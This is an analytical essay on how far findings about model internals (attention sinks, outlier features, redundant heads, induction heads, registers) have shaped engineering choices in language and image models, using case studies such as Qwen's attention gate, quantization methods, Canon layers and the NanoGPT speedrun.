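Alibaba's Qwen models use a gate much like the one from Qualcomm. It is also closely related to the learned sink. With Z as the sum of eˢ over all the tokens, a learned sink gives token i the weight

eˢⁱ / (Z + eᵇ) = (eˢⁱ / Z) × Z / (Z + eᵇ).

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every attended token, so it acts as a gate on the head's whole output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* extends the idea to ordinary sinks. In the example with three irrelevant words and b = 0, the gate is nearly closed, at 0.0005. A learned sink's gate depends only on the attention scores, whereas Qwen's model computes its gate directly from the current token's vector.

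The gate nearly eliminates attention sinks, but the published account suggests that Alibaba did not choose it for that purpose. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that they had been experimenting with an existing design in which a gate selected among several experts inside the attention layer. Most of the benefit remained when there was only one expert, so the gate itself had to be helping. They then compared more than 30 variants of gates in different places on perplexity, benchmark scores and stability.

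The researchers found that the best place for a gate was directly after each head's weighted average, and they investigated why it worked only afterwards. One of their explanations is that a gate there separates two matrix multiplications that the head applies to each value. Without a gate, the two amount to a single multiplication with limited capacity, so adding one lets the head compute more. The researchers also observed that the gates were usually nearly closed, and from this they "hypothesized" that gating would reduce attention sinks. Their measurements showed that it did.

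Their results also indicate how much the disappearance of the sinks mattered. These are models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |

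The shared gate achieved about 85% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, even though the first token still received 30% of the attention. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require removing the sink. Removing it may help with long texts. After the models' context was extended from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the long-text test RULER and the ungated one 31.7. Before the extension, the two scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that relying on sinks makes a model's context harder to extend, but they offer no rigorous theory.

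Interpretability mainly helped explain Qwen's gate after the fact. Qiu and colleagues name the Qualcomm paper as the closest work to theirs, and if they had read it before they started, they would have known that a gate could reduce extreme attention. But gates were also obvious to try, since they had been common in recurrent networks for decades and other groups had already put them on the output of attention.

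Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, fits the same reading. It says the company adopted the gate to address the limited capacity of those two multiplications. It mentions separately that the gate helps eliminate attention sinks and extreme activations, which keeps training numerically stable. The gate has since become standard in the Qwen family. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by LMSYS, which helps develop software for running models, says every generation from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 combined recurrent layers with gated attention.

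Other teams have since used the explanation as a reason to adopt the gate. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that uses it specifically to reduce attention sinks. For that team, the finding did come before the engineering choice, but the gate was already proven and they could have adopted it without the finding.

Researchers still don't fully understand why the gate affects sinks, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026) treats this as an open question. Even so, Qwen has used the gate in several generations of models. The effect can also be much weaker. In the very small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate only reduced attention on the first position from 31.6% to 26.1%. Individual ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could easily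 be due to chance.

### Outlier features and low-precision numbers

Interpretability researchers also published early on outlier features. In 2021 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, who studied what BERT and related models learn, were testing how robust pre-trained models are. They found that disabling a few dimensions of the layer outputs, involving less than 0.0001% of the weights, severely damaged the models. The same year, Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm found the outliers because 8-bit versions of BERT kept failing, and linked them to attention on the separator token. Dettmers and colleagues, who ran into the problem in much larger models, cite both groups as related work but designed their method around their own measurements.

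A row of activations shows why one value causes so much trouble. An 8-bit format can represent whole numbers from −127 to 127. To store other values, engineers divide them by a step size, round to the nearest whole number, and multiply by the step size again when they need the values back. The simplest choice of step is the largest value in the row divided by 127:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Step |
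|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row without an outlier | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −1.27 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| After rounding | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −1.27 | 0.60 | |
| Row with an outlier | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −1.27 | 127 | 1 |
| After rounding | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 127 | |

The outlier is preserved, but two of its neighbours become zero and the other two retain little more than their sign. An engineer could cap the range at 1.27 to protect the small values, but that would cut the outlier to a hundredth of its size, and models depend on their outliers. No setting works well without some knowledge of where the large values are.

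In November 2022 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues at MIT and Nvidia published SmoothQuant, which built on the observation that outliers stay in the same dimensions. The method divides each activation dimension by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, so their product is unchanged. If a dimension's activations reach 127 and its weights reach 1, dividing by about 11.3 makes both reach 11.3. The rounding step for the activations then falls from 1 to about 0.09, and the weights become somewhat harder to round. Every multiplication can run in 8 bits, whereas the method of Dettmers and colleagues has to handle the outlier dimensions separately, which takes extra time. The team reported speedups of up to 1.56 times and half the memory use, with negligible loss of accuracy.

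Both methods work around the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to stop them from forming, using their explanation of heads that do nothing. They trained BERT, which has 109 million parameters, with ordinary softmax and with the version that can reach zero:

| BERT trained with | Perplexity in 16-bit | Largest activation | Perplexity in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
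| Softmax that can reach zero | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |

The outliers almost disappeared, and so did nearly all of the damage from rounding. This is unusually good evidence that a finding about model internals was correct and useful, because the team used the mechanism to predict what would remove the outliers, and the prediction was right. However, their language models were tiny by current standards, and no leading open-weight model seems to use this softmax. The gate they proposed alongside it has been adopted much more widely, but mainly because of Alibaba's experiments.

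Large models now commonly use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and engineers usually protect against outliers by giving each small block of values its own step size. In the row above, the 127 would then reduce precision only within its own block. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss's weights in a format called MXFP4, in which 32 four-bit numbers share one eight-bit scale. This takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, as the model card states. The larger gpt-oss model takes up 60.8 gigabytes instead of about 218, so it fits on a single high-end chip.

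OpenAI's card mentions this compression only for weights, whereas outlier features are a problem in activations. These outliers matter more when engineers also do the arithmetic in 8 bits. DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits, and in its 2024 report it gave activation outliers as a reason for its fine-grained scaling. Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2-Flash in a similar way. Meta used a related method for some compressed versions of Llama 3.2. This method rotates the activations to spread an outlier's size over many dimensions, and undoes the rotation in the weights.

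Engineers therefore now routinely take outlier features into account, and they cite them in published reports as a reason for specific choices. This is probably the strongest case of engineers drawing on a fact about model internals. But compression researchers would very likely have found the outliers within the same year or two without outside help, as the Qualcomm team did. Engineers would certainly notice a model's perplexity rising from about 4 to over 1,000 after rounding, and checking for unusually large values is one of the first things they would try.

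### Redundant heads and layers

The analysis of attention heads came before any particular failure. In May 2019 two groups reported that trained transformers have far more heads than they need. Elena Voita and colleagues studied individual heads in translation models and found that the most important ones had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, tracking grammatical relations or picking out rare words. When they trained a model to switch off as many heads as possible, it switched off 38 of the 48 in its encoder, and its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points.

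Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig asked more directly whether models need so many heads. They could remove about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm. To decide which to remove first, they imagined multiplying each head's output by a switch ξ, set to 1, and measured how strongly the model's error L reacts to a small change in the switch:

importance of a head = average of |∂L/∂ξ|.

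A head with a low score should be safe to remove, because turning it down slightly makes little difference. Computing the score requires no knowledge of what the head does.

Removing attention heads never became a major way of saving money. Michel and his colleagues sped BERT up by at most 17.5% when they removed half of its heads. The possible memory saving is even smaller in current models, since attention accounts for only 0.96 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters in the larger gpt-oss model. Modern models make attention more efficient in other ways. In gpt-oss, for instance, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Noam Shazeer of Google introduced the predecessor of this design in late 2019 to reduce the time spent moving the cache in and out of memory, rather than to remove heads that do nothing.

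Interest in redundancy returned in 2024, this time in whole layers and mainly for the sake of compression. Because a layer only adds its output to the residual stream, a layer whose output is small relative to the stream changes little. The authors of *ShortGPT*, Xin Men and colleagues, measured this as

influence of a layer = 1 − average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it.

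A layer's influence is close to zero if it barely changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. Removing the quarter of Llama-2-13B's layers with the least influence lowered its MMLU score by only a few points. Andrey Gromov and colleagues used a similar measure on several model families. If they briefly retrained the model afterwards, they could remove up to about half of the layers before question-answering scores collapsed. Other abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, suffer when fewer layers are removed, so multiple-choice tests understate the damage.

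Pruning has since become a normal way to produce the smaller members of a model family. In 2024, Nvidia's Minitron project cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 and 4 billion, then retrained the smaller models to imitate the original. This took up to 40 times fewer tokens than training each from scratch. Meta made the smallest text models of Llama 3.2 by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia also used pruning to make versions of Nemotron-H, and Mistral pruned a larger model to create its Ministral 3 family.

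The importance scores in this work draw little on the studies of what heads do. Nvidia mainly ranked heads, neurons and dimensions by the size of their activations on a small sample of text. For layers, it also tried the score from *ShortGPT* and a test that removed each layer and measured perplexity. Even the formula of Michel and his colleagues has precedents outside interpretability. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky used practically the same idea, ranking each unit of a neural network by how sensitive the network's error was to a switch on that unit. Engineers had also pruned image networks with related scores shortly before 2019.

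The head studies may still have helped by showing that transformers tolerate large cuts, which made pruning look promising. Voita's group also explained which heads matter and why, which is the part of this work most characteristic of interpretability and the part pruning engineers have used least. One reason, in Nvidia's experience, is that retraining repairs so much of the damage that a rough ranking of components by importance is often enough. Nvidia's engineers also found that narrowing layers usually preserved quality better than removing whole layers. They learned this by comparing pruned models, and no study of individual heads could have replaced that comparison.

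### Who did the analysis

In all three cases, researchers who wanted to understand models described the pattern in public before the best-known engineering use of it. By the test of dates alone, interpretability came first every time. But the engineers then mostly repeated the analysis for their own purposes:

| Pattern | Early analysis aimed at understanding | Analysis that engineers built on |
|---|---|---|
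| Attention sinks | Attention and grammar in BERT, 2019 | Qualcomm's study of compression failures and the StreamingLLM plots, 2023 |
| Outlier features | Fragility of BERT-like models, 2021 | Measurements by Dettmers and colleagues, 2022 |
| Redundant parts | Roles and importance of heads, 2019 | Layer-removal studies and Nvidia's rankings, 2024 |

The papers also share authors. Guangxuan Xiao and Song Han worked on both SmoothQuant and StreamingLLM, and Mike Lewis of Meta worked on both StreamingLLM and the 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues. They are efficiency researchers who looked inside models when they needed to. They averaged attention maps, recorded the largest activations and measured how deletions affected perplexity. None of this required the more elaborate methods interpretability researchers have developed since.

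Whether these cases show that engineering has drawn heavily on interpretability therefore depends on whose work counts as interpretability. If anyone's analysis counts, attention sinks and outlier features are clear examples of use. Under a narrower definition, which includes only work by people whose main aim was to understand models, the evidence is limited to a few supporting citations and perhaps some shared background knowledge. The narrower definition matters more for whether publishing interpretability research speeds up AI development, because engineers would have kept inspecting their own broken models anyway.

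If this explanation is right, outside findings should matter least when something is obviously broken, because the failure shows engineers where to look, and more when a model works but could be better. Designers would see no fault in an ordinary transformer to suggest that short windows with a learned sink would score a few points higher than full attention, or that rotating fewer pairs would improve its handling of long texts. These improvements are the harder test of whether outside findings matter, and engineers are also more likely to find them by trying many variants and keeping the ones that score best.

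## Components found with and without interpretability

Engineers who try many variants sometimes arrive at the same design as people who started from a finding about model internals. Since 2021, for example, at least six groups have built language models with some version of a small component that mixes each token's vectors with those of the previous token. Some reasoned from induction heads, one ran an automated search, and one found by experiment that the component helped. Two groups built it before anyone had published a description of induction heads, so the design didn't depend on that finding.

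### Induction in one layer

An attention score depends only on the query at the current position and the key at the position being scored. In the first layer, each key comes from a single token. After the text "big red fox saw red", for example, an induction head should make "fox" more likely. To do so, it has to attend to "fox" because "red" came before it, but the first-layer key for "fox" contains nothing about "red". Normally a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about "red" to the vector for "fox", which is why induction takes two attention layers.

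Mixing the keys makes the earlier layer unnecessary. The new key is

k′_t = a·k_t + (1 − a)·k_{t−1},

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The values stay where they are. If a is small, the key at "fox" is mostly the key of "red", while the value there is still that of "fox".

Suppose a query for "red" scores 10 against the key of "red" and 0 against every other word's key, and a is 0.2. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. At the final "red", the head then attends as follows:

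| Token | Attention with ordinary keys | Mixed key | Score | Attention with mixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.002% | big | 0 | 0.03% |
| red | 50% | 0.2 red + 0.8 big | 2 | 0.25% |
| fox | 0.002% | 0.2 fox + 0.8 red | 8 | 99.4% |
| saw | 0.002% | 0.2 saw + 0.8 fox | 0 | 0.03% |
| red | 50% | 0.2 red + 0.8 saw | 2 | 0.25% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the two occurrences of "red" and copies "red", but with mixed keys it copies "fox". The previous token must have more weight than the current one in the mixed key, because "fox" and both occurrences of "red" would tie if a were 0.5.

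The two-layer requirement is about efficiency. Allen-Zhu (2025) points out in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* that a one-layer transformer can also recall tokens by gathering most of the text into one position and leaving the rest to the feed-forward layer. In his test of copying 500 tokens, this required vectors of at least 128 numbers, whereas 16 were enough with two layers or with one layer and mixing.

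### Six routes by date

| Date | Component | Stated reason | Interpretability finding used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Token shift in RWKV, a recurrent language model | It improved training | No |
| September 2021 | Convolutions on queries, keys and values in Google's Primer | An automated search selected it | No |
| March 2022 | "Smeared key" | To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning | Yes, for an experiment |
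| December 2022 onwards | Short convolutions in recurrent layers | In H3, to remember the previous token for recall | Yes for H3, unclear for many successors |
| November 2024 | KV shifting attention | To make induction heads easier to learn | Yes |
| May 2025 | Canon layers | Attention is a wasteful way to move information between neighbours | Cannot be settled |

Bo Peng, an independent developer, created RWKV and released early code in August 2021. Its token shift component feeds each layer a blend of the current token's vector and the previous one's. Peng found that this helped. In his notes, he suggested that because a token's vector has to both predict the next token and collect information for later tokens, the shifted part could concentrate on collecting information. In 2024 the RWKV team wrote that token shift makes induction heads possible within a single layer, and cited Anthropic's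 work. Token shift was three years old by then, so this explanation came after the fact.

David So and colleagues at Google developed Primer by having a program generate variants of the transformer, train them briefly and keep the best. The two most useful changes it found were squaring the output of the feed-forward layer's activation function and applying a short convolution, a weighted sum over three neighbouring tokens, to each head's queries, keys and values. The team reported that at 500 million parameters, Primer matched an established design with about a quarter of the computing.

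Anthropic first described induction heads in December 2021, after both of these releases. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues built the smeared key, which uses the formula above with a separate learned value of a for each head. This architecture change made in-context learning improve earlier in the training of deeper models and gave one-layer models an ability they normally lack. The finding about induction heads prompted the change, but the team made it to test a hypothesis and did not present the smeared key as a better architecture.

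Short convolutions entered recurrent layers mainly through H3, whose designers cited induction heads. Designers then used them in Mamba and in later versions of gated linear attention, a simple recurrent layer. Allen-Zhu traces his own implementation through these models to H3. Their designers may have kept the convolution for the same reasons as H3's designers or just because it worked. The convolution seems to matter a great deal. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba-2 in small-scale tests, performance fell to about the level of gated linear attention without a convolution. In those tests, the convolution contributed more than the elaborate memory Mamba is known for.

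### KV shifting and Canon layers

KV shifting attention, from the Chinese company Baichuan, is one of the clearest cases in which an interpretability insight led to a change in language transformers. In *KV shifting attention enhances language modeling*, first posted as a preprint in November 2024, Xu, Wang and Chen (2025) observe that many people had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to modify a transformer. Their method mixes keys with the formula above and mixes values in the same way with separate weights, adding only four parameters per head. They prove that one such layer can implement an induction head exactly, with vectors half as wide as those in the known two-layer construction.

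Xu and his colleagues first tested KV shifting on small models, using random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn the pattern. A one-layer model with KV shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary four-layer model was also slower than the one with KV shifting.

Canon layers are more general. Each one computes a learned, weighted sum of a token's vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it, then adds the result to the token's vector. Engineers can insert them at four points in every transformer layer: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward layer; and inside the feed-forward layer. Allen-Zhu, then at Meta, chose the design using artificial tasks that small models can learn. One task requires a model to follow a chain of links,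 such as from A to B to C, without writing down the steps. An ordinary 12-layer transformer got almost no four-step problems right, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step problems right.

Allen-Zhu opens his case for Canon layers with the same recall puzzle and two-layer argument as Anthropic's work, but his references include neither of Anthropic's papers on induction heads. The inspirations he names include residual connections and his own earlier experiments with a model that averaged recent tokens. He could have derived the two-layer argument himself, since it follows from how attention works. He could also have picked it up as common knowledge in the field, and he introduces transformers' ability to do this kind of recall as "widely recognized". The documents don't show which happened.

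Both components have unusually large training comparisons behind them. Each row gives average scores on standard tests, with eight tests for KV shifting and 13 for Canon layers, so only the gains within a row are meaningful:

| Component | Parameters | Training tokens | Score without | Score with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV shifting | 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.5 | 38.6 | 2.1 |
| KV shifting | 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.1 | 38.8 | 0.8 |
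| Canon layers | 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Canon layers | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| Canon layers | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 |

The results for KV shifting are promising but shaky. Xu and colleagues ran most experiments only once, on private data. Between 420 and 500 billion training tokens, the average score of the 2.9-billion-parameter model without KV shifting rose by 2.4 points, more than the final gain from KV shifting. The advantage also shrank over the three reported checkpoints, from 4.0 points to 2.1 in the smaller model and from 1.3 to 0.8 in the larger. KV shifting may therefore mostly speed up learning that would have happened anyway. But KV shifting did lower training loss at 1.5, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and at 1.5 billion it did so with all five random seeds.

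The evidence for Canon layers is stronger. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* covers 64 large training runs. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or more learning rates, and in all four transformer settings the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers matched the other model's final MMLU score after training on about 28% fewer tokens. The extra computation in his first implementation would have made the reduction in training time smaller, about 20%. A faster implementation, tested on a 4-billion-parameter model, added 2 to 3% to the time for each training step.

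These runs tested Canon layers together with partial rotation of a quarter of each head's dimensions, the same fraction as in Gemma 4, so the gains are for the two changes combined. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, used that fraction more than two years before the study of model internals behind Gemma's scheme.

### Competing explanations of the gains

Xu and colleagues at Baichuan disagree with Allen-Zhu about why mixing neighbouring tokens helps. They credit induction. They tested whether KV shifting helps a model learn which token usually follows a given pair, a purely local pattern, and found no improvement. They conclude that the benefit comes from letting a head match one token and read the value of its neighbour, rather than from blending local information.

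Their own ablation complicates this account. An induction head needs shifted keys but not shifted values, yet removing either shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter model made it perform worse. Shifted values let a head find a token and read what came before it, which may be useful but isn't induction.

Allen-Zhu thinks the benefit comes from local mixing in general. When he put Canon layers only in the first block, where they could replace a previous-token head, they gave only a small part of the improvement on multi-step tasks. Most of it came from later layers. Canon layers also helped when every name in a task was five to seven tokens long, too long for the four-token window to cover, and they gave large gains even with fixed random weights.

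Induction therefore likely explains only part of the benefit, and Baichuan's team likely found a good design for an incomplete reason. Their explanation may also have narrowed their search. They thought a two-token window was enough for induction heads, and a brief test of longer windows on keys and values supported this. Allen-Zhu found further gains by mixing before and inside the feed-forward layer, where someone thinking about induction heads would have had little reason to look.

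### Slow adoption in large models

Baichuan quickly adopted its own idea in Baichuan-M1, a 14-billion-parameter medical model released in early 2025. The company said it added short convolutions to the model's keys and values to reduce dependence on induction heads. An interpretability finding therefore motivated the design of a released model. But Baichuan-M1 was never among the most widely used models, and other companies did not quickly copy it.

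Much larger transformers followed in 2026. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters and, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, short convolutions in every layer, which he had rarely seen elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes the operation as reading the current token and the few hidden states before it. Marin, an open project, put similar convolutions in a model with 535 billion parameters.

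Allen-Zhu notes that both models came out after his results and apply the convolutions close to where he recommends. That is consistent with his work having influenced them but doesn't establish it. By 2026 a team could have taken the idea from Primer, RWKV, any Mamba-style model, Baichuan or the public speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, where the record code includes a "smear" module. Even the teams' own engineers might have trouble saying which source mattered.

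The five-year gap between Primer and Inkling is more likely due to unconvincing results in small experiments than to a shortage of ideas or explanations. Allen-Zhu found no clear benefit from Canon layers in ordinary transformers with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic work. Differences between random seeds were as large as the effect. The benefit became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data, and an 8-billion-parameter run of that length costs about $100,000.

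### Two changes to image models

Image models offer clearer examples of insight coming before a design change. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University developed a way to show which patterns in an image activate a given unit of a convolutional network, and applied it to AlexNet, which had won the main image recognition contest the year before. In the first layer, many filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns and few to anything in between. The second layer showed artefacts from sampling the image too sparsely.

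Both problems pointed to specific settings in AlexNet's first layer, where the filters were 11 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width to 7 pixels and the step to 2. The features looked cleaner, and the share of images for which the correct answer was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the next contest. VGG, a very influential network from 2014, used even smaller filters and steps, and its paper cited the 2013 entries as a precedent for reducing them. ResNet, which dominated the field after 2015, also starts with 7-pixel filters and a step of 2.

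Here the finding came first, Zeiler and Fergus gave it as their reason for the change, a comparison showed a benefit, and leading models adopted the change. Anyone tuning a network would eventually have varied filter width and step size, but the visualisation showed Zeiler and Fergus that these were the settings to change, and in which direction. Training one such network took more than a week at the time, so this probably saved the field months.

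Register tokens came out of a similar inspection. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria noticed that a method for locating objects worked poorly with DINOv2, Meta's image transformer, although it had worked well with the model's predecessor. They looked at DINOv2's internal vectors and found that about 2% of image patches, mostly in areas with little detail such as sky or plain walls, had vectors roughly ten times longer than normal. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these vectors and found that they contained less information than normal about their own part of the image and more about the whole image.

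Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model was overwriting patches it didn't need and using them to store general information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, and discarded them at the end. The long vectors disappeared from the patches. In DINOv2, the score for locating objects on one standard dataset rose from 35 to 55, while image classification accuracy rose by only about half a point. Meta published versions of DINOv2 with registers and kept four registers in DINOv3, its much larger 2025 successor.

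In 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues used interpretability to find a remedy that needs no retraining. They traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons, then redirected those neurons' activity to a token added to the finished model. This had much the same effect as training with registers, and it is useful to people who have already trained a model without them.

Registers are harder than filter sizes to find by ordinary tuning, because nobody adjusts the number of meaningless tokens by default. Even so, Mikhail Burtsev and colleagues had added memory tokens to language transformers in 2020 for other reasons. A day after Darcet's paper appeared, Xiao and colleagues posted their paper on attention sinks, which similarly proposed a dedicated sink token. Darcet's and Xiao's teams had both looked inside a misbehaving transformer and seen tokens serving a purpose unrelated to their content.

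### A component with no explanation

Gated feed-forward layers show how far a design can spread without any finding behind it. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google, later one of the authors of Primer, tested versions of the form

output = W₃(f(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x),

in which two different projections of the input multiply each other number by number. In the version called SwiGLU, f is a smooth curve that suppresses negative values. Shazeer made the matrices smaller to keep the number of parameters the same. The logarithm of perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.636, and scores on language tasks mostly improved. He wrote that he had no explanation and that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

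SwiGLU is now in most open-weight language models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. Nvidia's Nemotron models instead use the squared activation that Primer's search found, which also did not come from an interpretability finding.

Interpretability hasn't really explained SwiGLU's advantage since then. One clue from Shazeer's own results is that most of the benefit comes from multiplying the two projections. When he left out f, so that the layer only multiplied them, the logarithm of perplexity was 1.648, which preserves about 70% of the gain. In 2024 Michael Pearce and colleagues used this simplified layer for interpretability, because without f a researcher can work out from the weights alone how pairs of input features interact. Their method helps explain what such a layer has learned, but not why it learns better than an ordinary one.

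Allen-Zhu suggests that the two projections are easy to train together because both come directly from the same input, but he doesn't test this. Maxim Fishman and colleagues looked inside models and reported in 2024 that SwiGLU can amplify outliers during very long training runs in 8-bit precision until training becomes unstable. They proposed a modified version. Their finding may have helped engineers use the layer more safely, but engineers had already adopted SwiGLU by then.

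### How much delay multiple discovery implies

Historians and sociologists have long cited independent discoveries of the same thing to argue that individual discoverers matter less than they seem to. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If several people are close to an idea, removing one of them only delays it until another finds it. The same reasoning applies to removing a source of ideas, such as interpretability.

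Mixing neighbouring tokens would probably have arrived about as early without the discovery of induction heads, because RWKV and Primer used it first. Baichuan might not have built KV shifting when it did, but the component would have been available to anyone who wanted it. The discovery could still have led people to take the component seriously sooner, but slow adoption suggests that it had little such effect outside Baichuan and the researchers around H3.

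Token mixing makes a good case study because so many people found it, but for the same reason it can't represent components in general. People who have read about an idea can no longer find it independently, so a component with a single known origin may have been just as close to discovery elsewhere. Apparently separate discoveries can also share a source, which makes independent discovery look more common than it was. For example, OverFeat, another leading network of 2013, used the same smaller filters and steps in its most accurate version, but Fergus was one of its authors.

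Automated search and trial and error produced token mixing, so engineers could have had it without examining a trained model. Both 2023 teams relied on inspecting trained models to arrive at registers and sink tokens. Their papers appeared almost simultaneously, so neither team was essential, but the field may still have needed inspection. Burtsev's memory tokens suggest that it might have found the same design without inspection, though without knowing which problem the extra tokens solved.

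Most of these changes would probably have arrived within months, or a year or two at most, without the particular finding that inspired them. They are all small, easy to add and easy to judge by training a model with and without them, so trial and error works well. Longer delays are more plausible for changes whose benefits appear only in expensive runs, because nobody can try many variants at that scale and a good reason to test a particular one matters more. Canon layers were such a case, and Allen-Zhu paid for the large runs because the layers had succeeded on small artificial tasks.

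## What engineers report about finding improvements

Most published accounts don't report how many ideas failed before one worked, or how much each successful idea contributed. The best available exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors publish the code and training time for every record, and usually explain the change. In the best-documented stretch of the contest, changes that address known behaviours of attention heads account for about 7% of the time saved. Under a very broad definition of interpretability, the figure is 38%.

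Contestants must reach a loss, a measure of prediction error, of 3.28 on the web-text collection FineWeb, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first entry, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2. According to the project's early-2025 documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change almost anything except the text. Because results vary between runs, they must also repeat a run enough times to show statistically that it reaches the target.

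### Imported, adapted and invented ideas

In April 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a classification of the first 77 records. Together they had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by whether contributors had imported the main idea directly from a paper or library, adapted it substantially, or invented it during the contest.

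The speed-ups from separate changes multiply. If one change halves a 45-minute run and another cuts a third off what remains, the time falls to 22.5 minutes and then to 15. The factors are 2 and 1.5, and the total is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Minutes saved are a poor measure of each change's contribution because they depend on the order. Here the halving saves 22.5 minutes if it comes first but only 15 if it comes second. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which can be divided into shares:

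| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7× | 1.90 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 1.10 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6× | 0.47 | 14% |

The three factors multiply to about 32 instead of 31, and the shares add up to 101%, because of rounding.

Most of the gain therefore came from ideas that already existed. Contributors spent the first 20 records mainly catching up with published research. Only one of those records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a known technique, gave a speed-up of about 21×, or 89% of the total speed-up on a log scale.

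These categories don't show whether an idea came from interpretability. Engineers may invent a technique after looking inside a model, or import one from research that did the same. For example, the project says a 2024 paper by Zhanchao Zhou and colleagues inspired contributors to add extra vectors to the values in attention layers. The paper's title, "Value Residual Learning For Alleviating Attention Concentration In Transformers", refers to a pattern inside trained models. One record based on these extra vectors cut the time by 5%. Measuring interpretability's share requires checking the reasons for each change.

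### Dial's 28 seconds

Larry Dial, one of the most prolific contributors, published such reasons for 16 changes from the summer and early autumn of 2025. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Dial, 2025), he estimated how much time each change saved, for a total of 28 seconds. Crediting each change with a number of seconds is reasonable here because the total time fell by only about a fifth, so the order of the changes makes little difference.

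Two of the changes respond directly to known behaviours of attention heads. Dial noted that several heads in a transformer often become previous-token heads, and that attention is an inefficient way to look back one position. His smear module adds a little of the previous token's vector to each token's vector before the first layer:

new vector = current vector + g × previous vector,

where the model computes g from the current token. On average it learned a g of about 0.07. Dial estimated the saving at 1.5 seconds.

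The other change is an attention gate, similar to those in Qwen's models. Dial added it because attention has no built-in way to do nothing. To limit computation, the gate uses only 12 numbers from the token's vector. It greatly reduced the attention sink on the first token and saved about half a second.

Three other changes have a looser connection to the model's internals. A contributor saved 1.5 seconds by removing the first feed-forward layer after a test showed that the model depended on it less than on any other. Dial and others saved 4 seconds by widening the attention windows in stages during training. Dial had observed that the layers with long windows mainly used the dimensions that rotary encoding leaves unrotated, apparently to find similar tokens at any distance. He also widened the windows after training. He says this came from an insight into the last layer, which he gained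 by studying how the model perfectly predicted an odd web address, stickygooeycreamychewy.com, the second time it appeared.

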